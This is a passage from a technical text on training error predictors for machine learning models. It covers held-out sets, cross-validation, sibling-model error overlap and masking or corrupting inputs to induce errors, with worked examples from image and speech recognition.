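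Lafon and colleagues needed only 2.5% of the ImageNet training labels to beat CLIP's own confidence, but that is still about 30,000 images. CLIP's accuracy averaged 62.7% over their 13 classification datasets, and at that accuracy it would misclassify about 11,000 of 30,000 images. A base model with 5% error would need more than 200,000 labelled images to produce as many errors.

Engineers who use a public dataset as held-out data for a pretrained model should check, where possible, that the dataset was not part of the pretraining data. If the model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include the test questions and their answers, and it will then make fewer mistakes on them than on new questions.

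### Which mistakes go missing

The errors on held-out data are natural ones made by the base model itself. If the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model receives in use, common kinds of mistake appear in roughly the right proportions, and the base rate needs no correction. Rare kinds of mistake may not appear at all.

If a kind of mistake occurs on a fraction r of inputs, the chance that it is absent from m randomly chosen examples is (1 − r)^m, or about e^(−rm). A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 examples and a 22% chance of being absent from 15,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 examples, and even then the error predictor may have only one or two cases to learn from.

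A rare kind of mistake hardly affects the overall error rate, but there may be many such kinds. A hundred kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 inputs, would together affect 1% of inputs, which is a fifth of the mistakes made by a base model with 5% error. A held-out set of 5,000 examples would miss about 61 of the hundred kinds on average. The error predictor could still catch some of these if they resemble more common mistakes, or if the base model's internal activations look unusual when it makes them.

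More data from the same source doesn't help a predictor detect mistakes that only occur on data from other sources. The predictor that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions stayed close to chance on grade-school mathematics problems, no matter how many trivia questions they used.

Lafon and colleagues tested their ImageNet error predictor on two other image sets with the same classes. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

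| Test images | CLIP's own confidence | Predictor trained on ImageNet | After five more labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.7% | 54.8% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 70.9% | 73.1% | 54.4% |

The predictor worked well on ImageNet-V2, but on the sketches it was slightly worse than CLIP's own confidence. Five labelled sketches per class (5,000 in all) were enough to fix that. A modest number of labels from the setting where the base model will be used can therefore be more useful than a very large number from elsewhere.

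Another of their experiments supports this. They trained an error predictor on CC12M, about 12 million captioned images, and applied it to 12 classification datasets without further training. The predictor's false positive rate averaged 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for CLIP's own confidence, and the predictor was worse than CLIP's confidence on four of the 12 datasets.

### Reusing the tuning set

Most engineers already hold out a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. Training the error predictor on the same set saves data, but the base model is not independent of that set. Lahlou and colleagues treat a set used for tuning as part of the training data, because it influences which functions the model can learn.

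Choosing the version with the fewest errors on a set also favors versions that were lucky on that set. Suppose an engineer compares 20 versions of a base model on 5,000 examples, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. Each should make about 250 errors, with a standard deviation of about 15. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would make about 221. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so this gap is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions compared.

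The kinds of errors missing from the tuning set matter more than its slightly low error count. If the engineer has adjusted the training until the model handles the blurred images in the tuning set, an error predictor trained on that set will have few failures on blurred images to learn from, although the model may still fail on new ones. Training the error predictor on a separate held-out set avoids this. When data are too scarce for that, the engineer should at least test the error predictor on examples not used in tuning.

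### Retraining the base model on all the data

Retraining the base model on all the labelled data after the error predictor is finished would lower the base model's error rate, from 5.56% back to 5% in the split-size example with 30% held out. But the retrained model may fail on different inputs from the model whose errors the predictor learned.

The amount of harm depends on the error predictor's input. If its input is only the image or text, it still works, although its scores tend to be slightly too high because the new model is more accurate. If it uses the base model's hidden activations, it may fail completely. A network trained from a new random start can represent the same information in different activations, so the patterns the predictor learned may no longer indicate errors.

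Running the retrained model on the old held-out examples won't fix this. The model has trained on them, so almost all the error labels will be 0. The safe choices are to keep the base model that trained on less data, or to collect new labelled examples for the retrained one.

Lahlou and colleagues have a different solution for systems that gather labelled data over time. When a new example arrives, the system records the current base model's error on it, then adds the example to the training set and retrains the model. Each recorded error is a held-out error because the model had not yet trained on that example.

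The recorded errors come from older base models, most of them trained on less data than the current one. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor additional inputs that change as the training set grows, including estimates of how densely the training data cover the region around x and how much the predictions at x vary between models that fit the data. The predictor can then lower its score at x if the system has collected many examples nearby since it recorded an error there. In their experiments, the predictor's estimates were not reliable when x was its only input. There are no recorded errors to learn from before the first new examples arrive, so they can start the predictor with errors from repeated splits of the initial data, as in K-fold cross-validation.

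## Using errors from cross-validation

Cross-validation gives every labelled example an error label from a model that did not train on it, and the base model can still train on all the data. However, it requires several extra training runs, and the error labels come from models that share the base model's training recipe but make partly different mistakes.

### The procedure and its cost

1. Split the labelled data at random into K parts of equal size, called folds.
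2. Leave out one fold and train a model on the others, using the same recipe as for the base model.
3. Run this fold model on the left-out fold. For each example, record the model's output and an error label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
5. Train the base model on all the data.
6. Train the error predictor on the pooled records, then use it to score the base model on new inputs.

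The output and the error label in each record must come from the same model. The base model has trained on all these examples, so its outputs on them are usually correct and confident. Pairing those outputs with the fold models' error labels would train the predictor to treat very confident outputs as often wrong.

The procedure takes K + 1 training runs. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the K fold models together take as long to train as K − 1 full runs, so the total training time is K times that of the base model alone. The table assumes 50,000 labelled examples, a base model with 5% error, and an error rate proportional to n^−0.3, as in the earlier estimates for held-out data.

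| Folds | Examples per fold model | Fold models' error rate | Out-of-fold errors | Total computing, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 6.16% | 3,078 | 2 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 5.35% | 2,673 | 5 |
| 10 | 45,000 | 5.16% | 2,580 | 10 |

Ten folds yield ten times as many errors as holding out a tenth of the data once. With more folds, each fold model trains on more data, so it is more like the base model but makes slightly fewer errors. With 50,000 training examples, leaving out one at a time would take 50,000 training runs. Ten runs may be practical for a small image classifier. Pretraining a large language model ten times for this purpose would be impractical, but fine-tuning it several times may be practical.

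Wrong labels show up as errors in cross-validation because a fold model can't memorize the label of an example it wasn't trained on. If 1% of the 50,000 labels are wrong and the fold models usually predict the true label, about 500 of the recorded errors will be labelling mistakes.

### Stacked generalization and Platt scaling

The idea of training a second model on out-of-fold results goes back at least to Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992), which describes a general version of it. Wolpert trained "level 0" models on part of the data and used them to predict the rest, then trained a "level 1" model on those predictions and the correct answers. The method was mainly meant for combining several models, but it also worked with a single one. In that case, the level 1 model estimates the level 0 model's error on a given question, and the system uses that estimate to correct the answer.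 Training the level 1 model to predict whether the answer is right or wrong, instead of the size of the error, makes it an error predictor.

Wolpert mostly considered leaving out one example at a time, and suggested fewer splits for models that are slow to train. The level 1 model could take as input a level 0 model's guess, the question, or the vector from the question to its nearest training example. Before answering new questions, he retrained the level 0 models on all the data, so the level 1 model was applied to models slightly different from those used to train it.

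Platt (1999) dealt with a narrower problem. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and gives each input a score f, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The score isn't a probability, so he fitted a sigmoid curve that converts it into one:

Pr(positive class | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

Fitting the sigmoid's parameters A and B on the training set gives poor results, because training pushes many examples to a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new inputs don't typically get such scores. Three-fold cross-validation avoids this problem. The engineer trains on two thirds of the data, scores the remaining third, and rotates until every example has an out-of-fold score. The engineer then fits the sigmoid to these scores and applies it to a machine trained on all the data. If the sigmoid gives the positive class a probability of 0.8, the machine's positive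 answer has a 20% chance of being wrong.

Small differences between the fold models and the final model do little harm when there are only two parameters to fit. But an error predictor that takes a whole image as input can learn much more detailed patterns, including some that hold only for the fold models.

### Repeated random splits in DEUP

The cross-validation procedure that Lahlou and colleagues use to start their error predictor differs slightly from the standard one. Each pass works as follows:

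1. Divide the N₀ labelled examples at random into K equal subsets.
2. Train a new model on K − 1 of them.
3. Compute the model's loss on each example in the remaining subset and add the results to the error dataset.

The next pass begins with a new random division, and the passes continue until the error dataset reaches a chosen size, a small multiple of N₀. Each pass takes one training run and adds N₀/K results, so collecting m·N₀ results requires m·K runs. With K = 5 subsets and m = 3, the total is 15 runs.

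Because the divisions are independent, some examples are left out several times and others never are. After five runs with five subsets, each example has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never having been left out, compared with zero in ordinary cross-validation. After 15 runs the chance is 3.5%. Repetition helps because it gives many examples several error labels from different models. If 40% of training runs get an example wrong, the average of several labels comes closer to 0.4 than a single label of 0 or 1 does.

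### How many errors do siblings share?

Out-of-fold errors measure the training procedure more than the model it produced. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise. With the inputs fixed, the cross-validation estimate of error is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the full data, so it can't be used to tell whether that model is better or worse than usual. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) similarly describes cross-validation in general as evaluating a training procedure, not the particular model it produces.

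These results concern the overall error rate, but an error predictor also depends on whether siblings fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often networks disagree helps to estimate this. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same recipe and measured how often the two disagreed on test images. If both networks have error rate e, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2e. In practice it was close to e.

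This is enough to estimate the overlap between their errors. Let s be the share of inputs on which both networks are wrong, and d the share on which both are wrong but give different answers. The networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share 2(e − s) of inputs, or when both are wrong in different ways. So

disagreement = 2(e − s) + d

Setting this equal to e gives

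s = (e + d)/2

With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so d = 0 and s = e/2. The base model then shares only half of a sibling's errors. With more classes, the overlap can be larger.

Suppose the two models each misclassify 500 of 10,000 new inputs in a two-class task, and 250 of those errors are shared. A predictor that learned the sibling's errors perfectly would catch half of the base model's errors, and half of the inputs it flagged would be false positives. That is still far better than chance, because the base model is wrong on 50% of the inputs that the sibling gets wrong but only 2.6% of the rest.

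Jiang and colleagues report averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each. The last column is calculated from their figures with d = 0, which gives the smallest possible overlap.

| Difference between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement | Smallest share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training data and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% | 48% |
| Random start only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 54% |
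| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 55% |

With five folds, each fold model trains on 80% of the base model's data, so its overlap with the base model is probably between those in the first and second rows.

### Why the equality sometimes fails

Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error on average if the recipe's networks are well calibrated as a group. Well calibrated means, for example, that among images that 30% of the networks call a cat, 30% really are cats. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested this condition with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even in the ordinary test set, and worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. They also pointed out that the condition can't be checked without labels.

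The original experiments included exceptions too. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others, and for pretrained networks the equality failed from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs. It has held better on data similar to the training data, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) still cites disagreement as an accurate estimate of test error on such data.

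When the equality fails, the more general formula s = e − (disagreement − d)/2 gives the overlap. Suppose two binary classifiers each err on 30% of a set of unfamiliar inputs but disagree on only 10%. Both are wrong on 25%, so they share five sixths of their errors. Cross-validation can work well for these failures if the folds contain such inputs, because models trained by the recipe make mostly the same mistakes.

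### What the predictor misses

Much of what siblings don't share would be hard to learn from any source, so an overlap of one half is a smaller loss than it sounds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Each test image had its own error rate across runs, and apart from these rates, errors on different images were almost independent. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

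So knowing which other images a training run got wrong hardly helps to predict whether it will get a given image wrong. Even if an engineer had held-out errors from the base model, a predictor that takes only the image as input could learn little more from them than each image's error rate across runs. Out-of-fold errors also provide that information. A predictor that also takes the base model's confidence as input may do better, since the confidence comes from the base model's own run.

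Jordan's results also support the estimate that siblings share half their errors in two-class tasks. If an image's error rate across runs is ε, two independent runs both get it wrong with probability ε², so s is the average of ε². If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the error rate on n test images is the average of ε(1 − ε) divided by n, which is (e − s)/n. His formula for two-class tasks gives a variance of e/(2n), so s is again e/2. Across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula fitted the measured variances with R² = 0.996.

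He found that runs differ more systematically when fine-tuning is unstable and when the kind of input changes. Across repeated fine-tuning runs, the estimated true error rate of the language model BERT-Large had a standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 on sketches. A deployed model may therefore do poorly on a whole group of inputs that other models trained the same way handle well.

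A predictor trained on out-of-fold errors learns which inputs are hard for models trained with the same procedure. Its training data contains no examples of weaknesses unique to the deployed model, such as those caused by an unlucky training run or by later changes such as compression. Finding these weaknesses requires testing the deployed model on new labelled data.

The fold models also train on less data than the base model. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that cross-validation therefore usually overestimates the error of a model trained on the full dataset. Under the n^−0.3 assumption, five folds give about 7% more errors than the full model would make on new data, and two folds give about 23% more. These figures may be too low for some tasks. When Jordan removed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy fell from 94.42% to 87.5%, which implies that error scales as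 about n^−0.5. With that exponent, five folds would give 12% more errors and two folds 41% more.

Lowering all the scores by the same factor corrects the average but not the distribution of the extra errors, which probably fall mostly on unusual inputs. If the dataset contains only one photograph of a rare mushroom, the photograph's error label comes from a model trained without it, whereas the base model was trained on it.

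### Predictors that read internal activations

Pooling the folds works when the error predictor's inputs mean the same thing for every model. Output probabilities meet this condition because each output stands for the same class in every model. The meaning of internal activations generally differs between models, which is also why retraining the base model can break a predictor that uses them. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, swaps their activations but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* notes that researchers often have to reorder the neurons of separately trained networks before they can align them.

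If the twelfth neuron responds to fur in one fold model and to wheels in another, a logistic regression on the pooled activations must give fur and wheels the same weight. Training a separate error predictor for each fold doesn't solve this, because the base model assigns features to neurons differently from any of the fold models.

The simplest solution is to give the error predictor only the model's outputs. Useful inputs include the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy. *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, a study of how to combine models, found that the second-level model did best when it received the first-level models' confidence as well as their answers. With this approach, the error predictor misses any signs of error that appear in the hidden layers but not in the output.

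Another option is to start all the models from the same pretrained network. If the engineer freezes that network and trains only a new final layer for each fold, the activations below that layer are identical in every fold model and in the base model. Fine-tuning the whole network for each fold may make the activations drift apart, and there is little evidence on how far. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reviews recent studies of how reinforcement learning changes language models internally and finds none that compared the changes with the variation between repeated training runs.

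The density and variance inputs that Lahlou and colleagues use for growing datasets help here too, because both describe an example in relation to a particular model's training data. For each out-of-fold record, they compute the two numbers from the training data used in that pass. When the predictor is in use, they compute the numbers from the current model's full training set, which can also reduce the bias from smaller training sets. Another input flags whether the example was in the model's training set. With this flag, errors from the training set can be added as well, from which the predictor learns that uncertainty is low at points the model has already seen.

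Giving the predictor the example itself as an input helped on some of the tasks tested and hurt on others. Training the predictor with density and variance as inputs takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks.

### Keeping related examples together

As with a single held-out set, related examples should be in the same fold. If every frame in a video dataset has a near-copy and the engineer assigns frames to five folds at random, a left-out frame's near-copy has an 80% chance of being in the fold model's training data.

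The right way to group examples depends on how people will use the system. If a medical classifier will be used on new patients at the same hospital, all scans of one patient should go into the same fold. If it will also be used at new hospitals, all scans from one hospital should go into the same fold, although this requires data from several hospitals and makes the models trained on the remaining folds weaker.

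In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how much the choice of folds can matter. They adjusted the probabilities of Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option in a list, separately for each type of question. Laya's average calibration error was 0.143 before the adjustment, and they estimated its error after the adjustment in two ways.

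| Folds | Calibration error after adjustment | Models improved, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.073 | 31 |
| One of seven evaluation sets left out at a time | 0.099 | 21 |

The second column covers the released Laya model, and the third also includes retrained versions. Random folds made the adjustment look more reliable than it was on a new kind of text. The texts and labels were all synthetic, so the difference may be larger or smaller on real data.

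Lahlou and colleagues used grouped folds to produce errors on unfamiliar inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they left out whole classes, so each fold model was tested on kinds of object absent from its training data. They tested the error predictor on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The rank correlation between its scores and the base model's actual loss was 0.426, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble of networks. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.933 for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

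### Recent uses of cross-fitting

Cross-fitting means fitting a model on some folds and applying it to the fold left out. If the base model never trained on the labelled data, only the second stage needs cross-fitting. Khan and Misri, for example, kept Laya fixed and cross-fitted only the adjustment of its probabilities, so all the recorded mistakes were Laya's own. The calculations took about 21 milliseconds. An engineer with a pretrained base model can cross-fit an error predictor in the same way, using each labelled example to both train and test it.

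Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use cross-fitting to evaluate new language models with fewer test questions. They predict a new model's score on each question from the scores of other models and from its own scores on a small sample. For the sampled questions, they leave out one fold at a time, so that no prediction uses the score it is trying to predict. They then correct the average:

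estimated score = average prediction over all questions + average of (actual − predicted) over the sampled questions

The correction removes the systematic error that would come from relying on other models, and the resulting confidence intervals were up to 30% narrower than those from the sampled scores alone.

The same formula can correct an error rate predicted from siblings' mistakes. Suppose the error predictor gives an average error probability of 5.4% over 10,000 new inputs. On 1,000 of these with known answers, its average is 5.5%, but the base model's actual error rate is 4.8%. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 5.4% + 4.8% − 5.5%, or 4.7%. This adjusts the overall rate but not the ranking of the inputs, which still comes from the siblings' errors.

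## Masking and corrupting inputs

An engineer can get errors from the base model itself by making its training inputs harder, for example by masking them, blurring them or adding noise. This needs no new labels or retraining, whereas cross-validation takes several training runs and collects errors from sibling models. However, the induced errors may differ from the natural errors the base model makes in use.

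### The procedure

1. Alter a labelled training input, for example by adding noise to a photograph or blanking out part of a recording.
2. Keep the original correct answer.
3. Run the frozen base model on the altered input and record an error label.
4. Repeat with other inputs and other random alterations.
5. Train the error predictor on the altered inputs and their error labels. If it also takes the base model's outputs or activations, these must come from the same run as the label.

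In *Fibres of Failure* (2018), a classifier got 95 of 10,000 handwritten digits wrong. After 25% random binary flips to the images, it got 5,955 wrong and 4,045 right.

The correct answer must still be correct after the input is altered. Kalita and Singh (2026) checked this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* for six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. A vision-language model that was not shown the labels gave the original class for all 360 altered images and all 60 clean ones. Heavier alterations can remove the evidence for the answer. If a mask covers a whole spoken word, the transcript is still correct, but a speech recogniser can only guess the word from its context.

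### A confidence module for speech recognition

*Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) used masking to train an error predictor on the base model's own training data. The base model was a speech recogniser that writes a transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, trained on 100 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. The error predictor is a network with one hidden layer, and it adds 0.4% to the recogniser's 184 million parameters. Its inputs for each token are the token itself, the recogniser's internal state and a summary of the audio the recogniser is attending to.

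The recogniser had already trained on speech with two masks over stretches of time and two over bands of frequencies. To make it get more words wrong, Li and colleagues used ten time masks when training the error predictor and raised the maximum length of each from 40 to 50 frames. If mask lengths are drawn uniformly from zero to the maximum, as is usual, the time masks cover about 250 frames on average, up from 40, before subtracting overlaps.

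For each masked recording, the frozen recogniser produced its eight best transcripts. Li and colleagues aligned each with the correct transcript by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the correct transcript is "A B C D" and the recogniser writes "A C C D", the error labels are 0, 1, 0, 0. A word the recogniser leaves out gets no label, because there is no token to attach it to.

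The table compares the error predictor with the recogniser's softmax confidence. Its "AUC" is the area under the precision-recall curve with correct tokens as the positive class, so even random scores get a high value.

| Test speech | Word error rate | AUC, softmax | AUC, error predictor | NCE, softmax | NCE, error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 7.5% | 0.976 | 0.990 | −0.195 | 0.189 |
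| LibriSpeech, harder | 21.6% | 0.912 | 0.958 | 0.131 | 0.019 |

NCE is normalized cross-entropy, which measures how good the scores are as probabilities:

NCE = (H₀ − H) / H₀

H is the average cross-entropy of the scores, and H₀ is the average cross-entropy if every token's score were the overall share of correct tokens. NCE is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for scores no better than that constant.

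On the harder speech, the error predictor ranks tokens better than softmax confidence does, but its probabilities are worse. Li and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a rescaling curve fitted to separate development recordings, which is the method's only use of held-out data. The curve keeps the order of the scores and raises the error predictor's NCE to 0.275, compared with 0.172 for rescaled softmax confidence.

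The predictor also worked on recordings of people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles, where the AUC for whole words rose from 0.935 to 0.970.

These results don't show how much the masking helped, because Li and colleagues did not train the error predictor without the extra masks. The softmax baseline was also weaker because the recogniser was trained with label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct token to the others. Without label smoothing, softmax confidence alone reached an AUC of 0.985 on clean speech and 0.950 on harder speech, close to the error predictor's results. But training without it raised the recogniser's word error rates to 10.6% and 24.6%, so a separate error predictor is still useful because it can be used with the more accurate recogniser.

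Such a predictor can still miss many errors. In *Error Correction by Paying Attention to Both Acoustic and Confidence References*, Shu, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a similar one for Mandarin that classified 96.4% of characters correctly but caught only 48.5% of the wrong characters.

### Learning to detect the alteration

Suppose an engineer has 50,000 clean training images, of which the base model gets 50 wrong, and adds a heavily blurred copy of each. If the base model gets every blurred copy wrong, a predictor that only detects blur has an AUROC of 0.9995 on this dataset. On new images without blur, the predictor gives every image the same score, so it detects natural errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

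The remedy is to include altered inputs that the base model still gets right, but a few are not enough. If the base model gets 40% of the blurred copies right, the blur detector's AUROC on the mixed dataset is still 0.86, because almost all the errors are on blurred images and most of the correct cases are on unblurred ones.

Leaving out the clean images doesn't solve the problem if the strength of the alteration varies. Suppose half of the images have mild blur and the base model gets 10% of them wrong, while the other half have strong blur and it gets 90% wrong. A predictor that measures only blur then has an AUROC of 0.90.

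The engineer can remove this shortcut by choosing equal numbers of errors and correct cases at each strength of each alteration. The strength then carries no information about the error label, so the predictor has to learn why the base model fails on one blurred image and not on another with the same blur. Balancing the cases this way inflates the predicted error probabilities, but a base-rate correction can fix that.

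A simple check is to train a second predictor using only the type and strength of each alteration. If the full predictor does no better, it has probably learned only to recognize alterations. Even if it does better, it may have learned patterns that occur only in altered inputs, so it also needs a test on errors the model makes on unaltered inputs.

Combining different kinds of failure in one positive class creates a similar risk. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) trains a classifier on a network's activations to separate correctly processed images from a group of corrupted, unfamiliar, adversarial and misclassified images. Such a classifier could score well overall mostly by detecting the images that look unusual, so researchers have to report the score for ordinary misclassified images separately.

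### Choosing the strength

The size of a change to the input poorly predicts its effect on the base model. Kalita and Singh measured both for image classifiers built from frozen pretrained networks.

| Alteration | Images | Average distance from original | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 10% | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 2.8% |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 21.7% |
| Slight random noise | STL-10 photographs | 2.6 | 1.8% |
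| Slight random noise | Retinal scans | 2.6 | 21.9% |

JPEG compression changed the CIFAR-10 images half as much as the brightness change did, but it altered nearly eight times as many predictions. The same noise had little effect on photographs but a large effect on retinal scans. An engineer should therefore set the strength of each alteration separately for each dataset, by measuring the base model's error rate on the altered inputs.

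A sensible choice is the weakest alteration that produces enough errors. Stronger alterations produce errors faster, but they make the inputs less like those the model will receive in use. Repeating the process with other random masks or noise also gives more errors, but many will be on the same images.

The base model may make few errors on alterations it saw in training, because it has learned to handle them. The engineer then has to use stronger versions, as Li and colleagues did, or different alterations.

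Even well-chosen mild alterations may teach the predictor little that the base model's confidence doesn't already show. Kalita and Singh explain why with the logit margin, the gap between a classifier's two highest raw scores. An alteration changes the answer only if another class gains enough on the top class to close this gap. If γ is the margin and Δ is the change in the vector of raw scores, a changed answer requires

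γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

Images whose answers change when altered have a small margin, a large change in scores, or both. The margin can be computed from the clean image, so the alteration adds information only if, among images with the same margin, it changes the scores more on those the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of the change separated errors from correct cases with an AUROC of 0.515. A score based on the prediction's stability under all six alterations had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. Although these experiments did not train a predictor on induced errors, they suggest that such a predictor should beat softmax confidence on unaltered images before anyone uses it.

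### Training on outlier images and mixtures

Another approach retrains the base model to be less confident on unusual inputs. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the model to give every class the same probability on them. It works well for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes, but *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that it can make ordinary misclassifications harder to detect.

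They propose a different way to use the outlier images. OpenMix blends each one with a training image and adds a "reject" class to the classifier. If x is a training image with label y, and x′ is an outlier, the new image is

λx + (1 − λ)x′

and its target is a probability of λ for class y and 1 − λ for the reject class. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for reject. The reject class is only for training. In use, the confidence score is the highest probability among the ordinary classes.

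The table gives the AUROC for detecting misclassified images by softmax confidence after each kind of training.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13% | 90.02% | 92.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14% | 93.09% | 94.81% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14% | 91.44% | 93.57% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91% | 83.81% | 85.83% |
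| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50% | 86.36% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20% | 84.25% | 87.45% |

Outlier exposure lowers the AUROC in all six cases, although the first two differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The drop is clearer on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure also lowers the model's confidence on images it classifies correctly and packs the images of each class closer together in the network's internal representation. Both effects make correct and incorrect predictions harder to tell apart.

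The target assigned to the altered images has a large effect on AUROC. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, blending images without a reject class and spreading the outlier's share of the target over the ordinary classes reduced AUROC to 87.13%. Using a reject class without blending gave 91.15%, and combining the two gave 92.09%.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how close the blended images were to the training data. The benefit was largest at a medium distance, which again suggests that the strength of an alteration needs tuning. Random noise also worked as the outlier set, but real images worked better.

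Yan and Weng (2025) tested OpenMix independently in *RAT*. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.955, a larger gain than Zhu and colleagues reported, but from a lower starting point. Accuracy fell from 97.55% to 97.12%. Yan and Weng mainly object that OpenMix needed 300,000 extra images, six times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their own method needs no extra images because it makes adversarial changes to the training images.

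Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, also avoid extra data. Their models recognize actions from two kinds of input, such as video and optical flow (how each part of the picture moves). To imitate a conflict between the two, they swap 32 to 256 of one input's internal features with the same number from the other. The more features they swap, the more of the training target they assign to an added outlier class. Together with a second change to the training loss, this improved AUROC by up to 1.63% over the best earlier method.

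OpenMix and feature swapping set the target by a formula, without checking whether the base model gets the altered input wrong. They also change the base model and therefore its mistakes, so they can't be used when that model must stay as it is.

### Which mistakes carry over

A predictor trained on corrupted inputs works best when the inputs it is later used on have similar corruptions. Kalita and Singh used labelled images to train detectors that combine confidence with stability under mild alterations, then measured how much the stability scores improved error detection on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

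| Training images for the detector | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| Same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

Almost all the benefit disappeared when the training images contained no noise. When the detector had not trained on blurred images, the stability scores reduced its AUROC on them by 0.046.

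An error predictor trained on masked speech can also help on other kinds of speech, though the gain varies. Li, Zhang and colleagues followed up the 2020 work with *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021), again training an error predictor on heavily masked audiobooks. Compared with softmax confidence, the predictor reduced the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where words are wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected at the same rate) by 24% on clean audiobooks and on recorded talks, but by only 8% on telephone conversations.

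They then added untranscribed telephone speech to the training data, using the recogniser's transcripts of the unmasked recordings as the correct answers for masked versions of the same recordings. Together with features from a language model trained on conversational text, this lowered the equal error rate on telephone speech from 18.6% to 14.8%.

Labels that treat the recogniser's own unmasked output as correct capture the errors that masking causes but miss the errors the recogniser already made without it. If the recogniser gets a word wrong in the same way with and without the mask, the two transcripts agree and the error label is 0.

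Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, train a system to ask speakers to repeat words that the recogniser probably misheard because of noise. They run the same frozen recogniser on distant and close microphone recordings of the same conversations, and label the places where the transcripts differ as errors. They deliberately leave out mistakes that appear in both transcripts, which often include confusions between words that sound alike. This suits their system, since repeating the word wouldn't help, but a general error predictor trained on these labels would miss such mistakes.

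Replacing the close recordings with synthetic speech made from the correct transcripts lowered the average precision for detecting errors by at most 1.8 percentage points on three of the four collections. On the fourth, it fell from 59.8% to 51.5%, so synthetic clean speech is not always an adequate substitute.

Clean held-out speech has the opposite weakness, because it contains natural errors but few caused by noise. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trained an error predictor on 100 hours of audiobooks that their recogniser had not trained on, without extra masking. On clean test speech, the average gap between token confidence and accuracy was 0.30%, compared with 1.75% for softmax confidence. They report that the method fails when a predictor trained on clean speech scores noisy speech. If the recogniser will receive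 both kinds of speech, an engineer could train the predictor on both clean held-out recordings and altered ones, and test it separately on each.

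## Attacking and generating inputs to trigger failures

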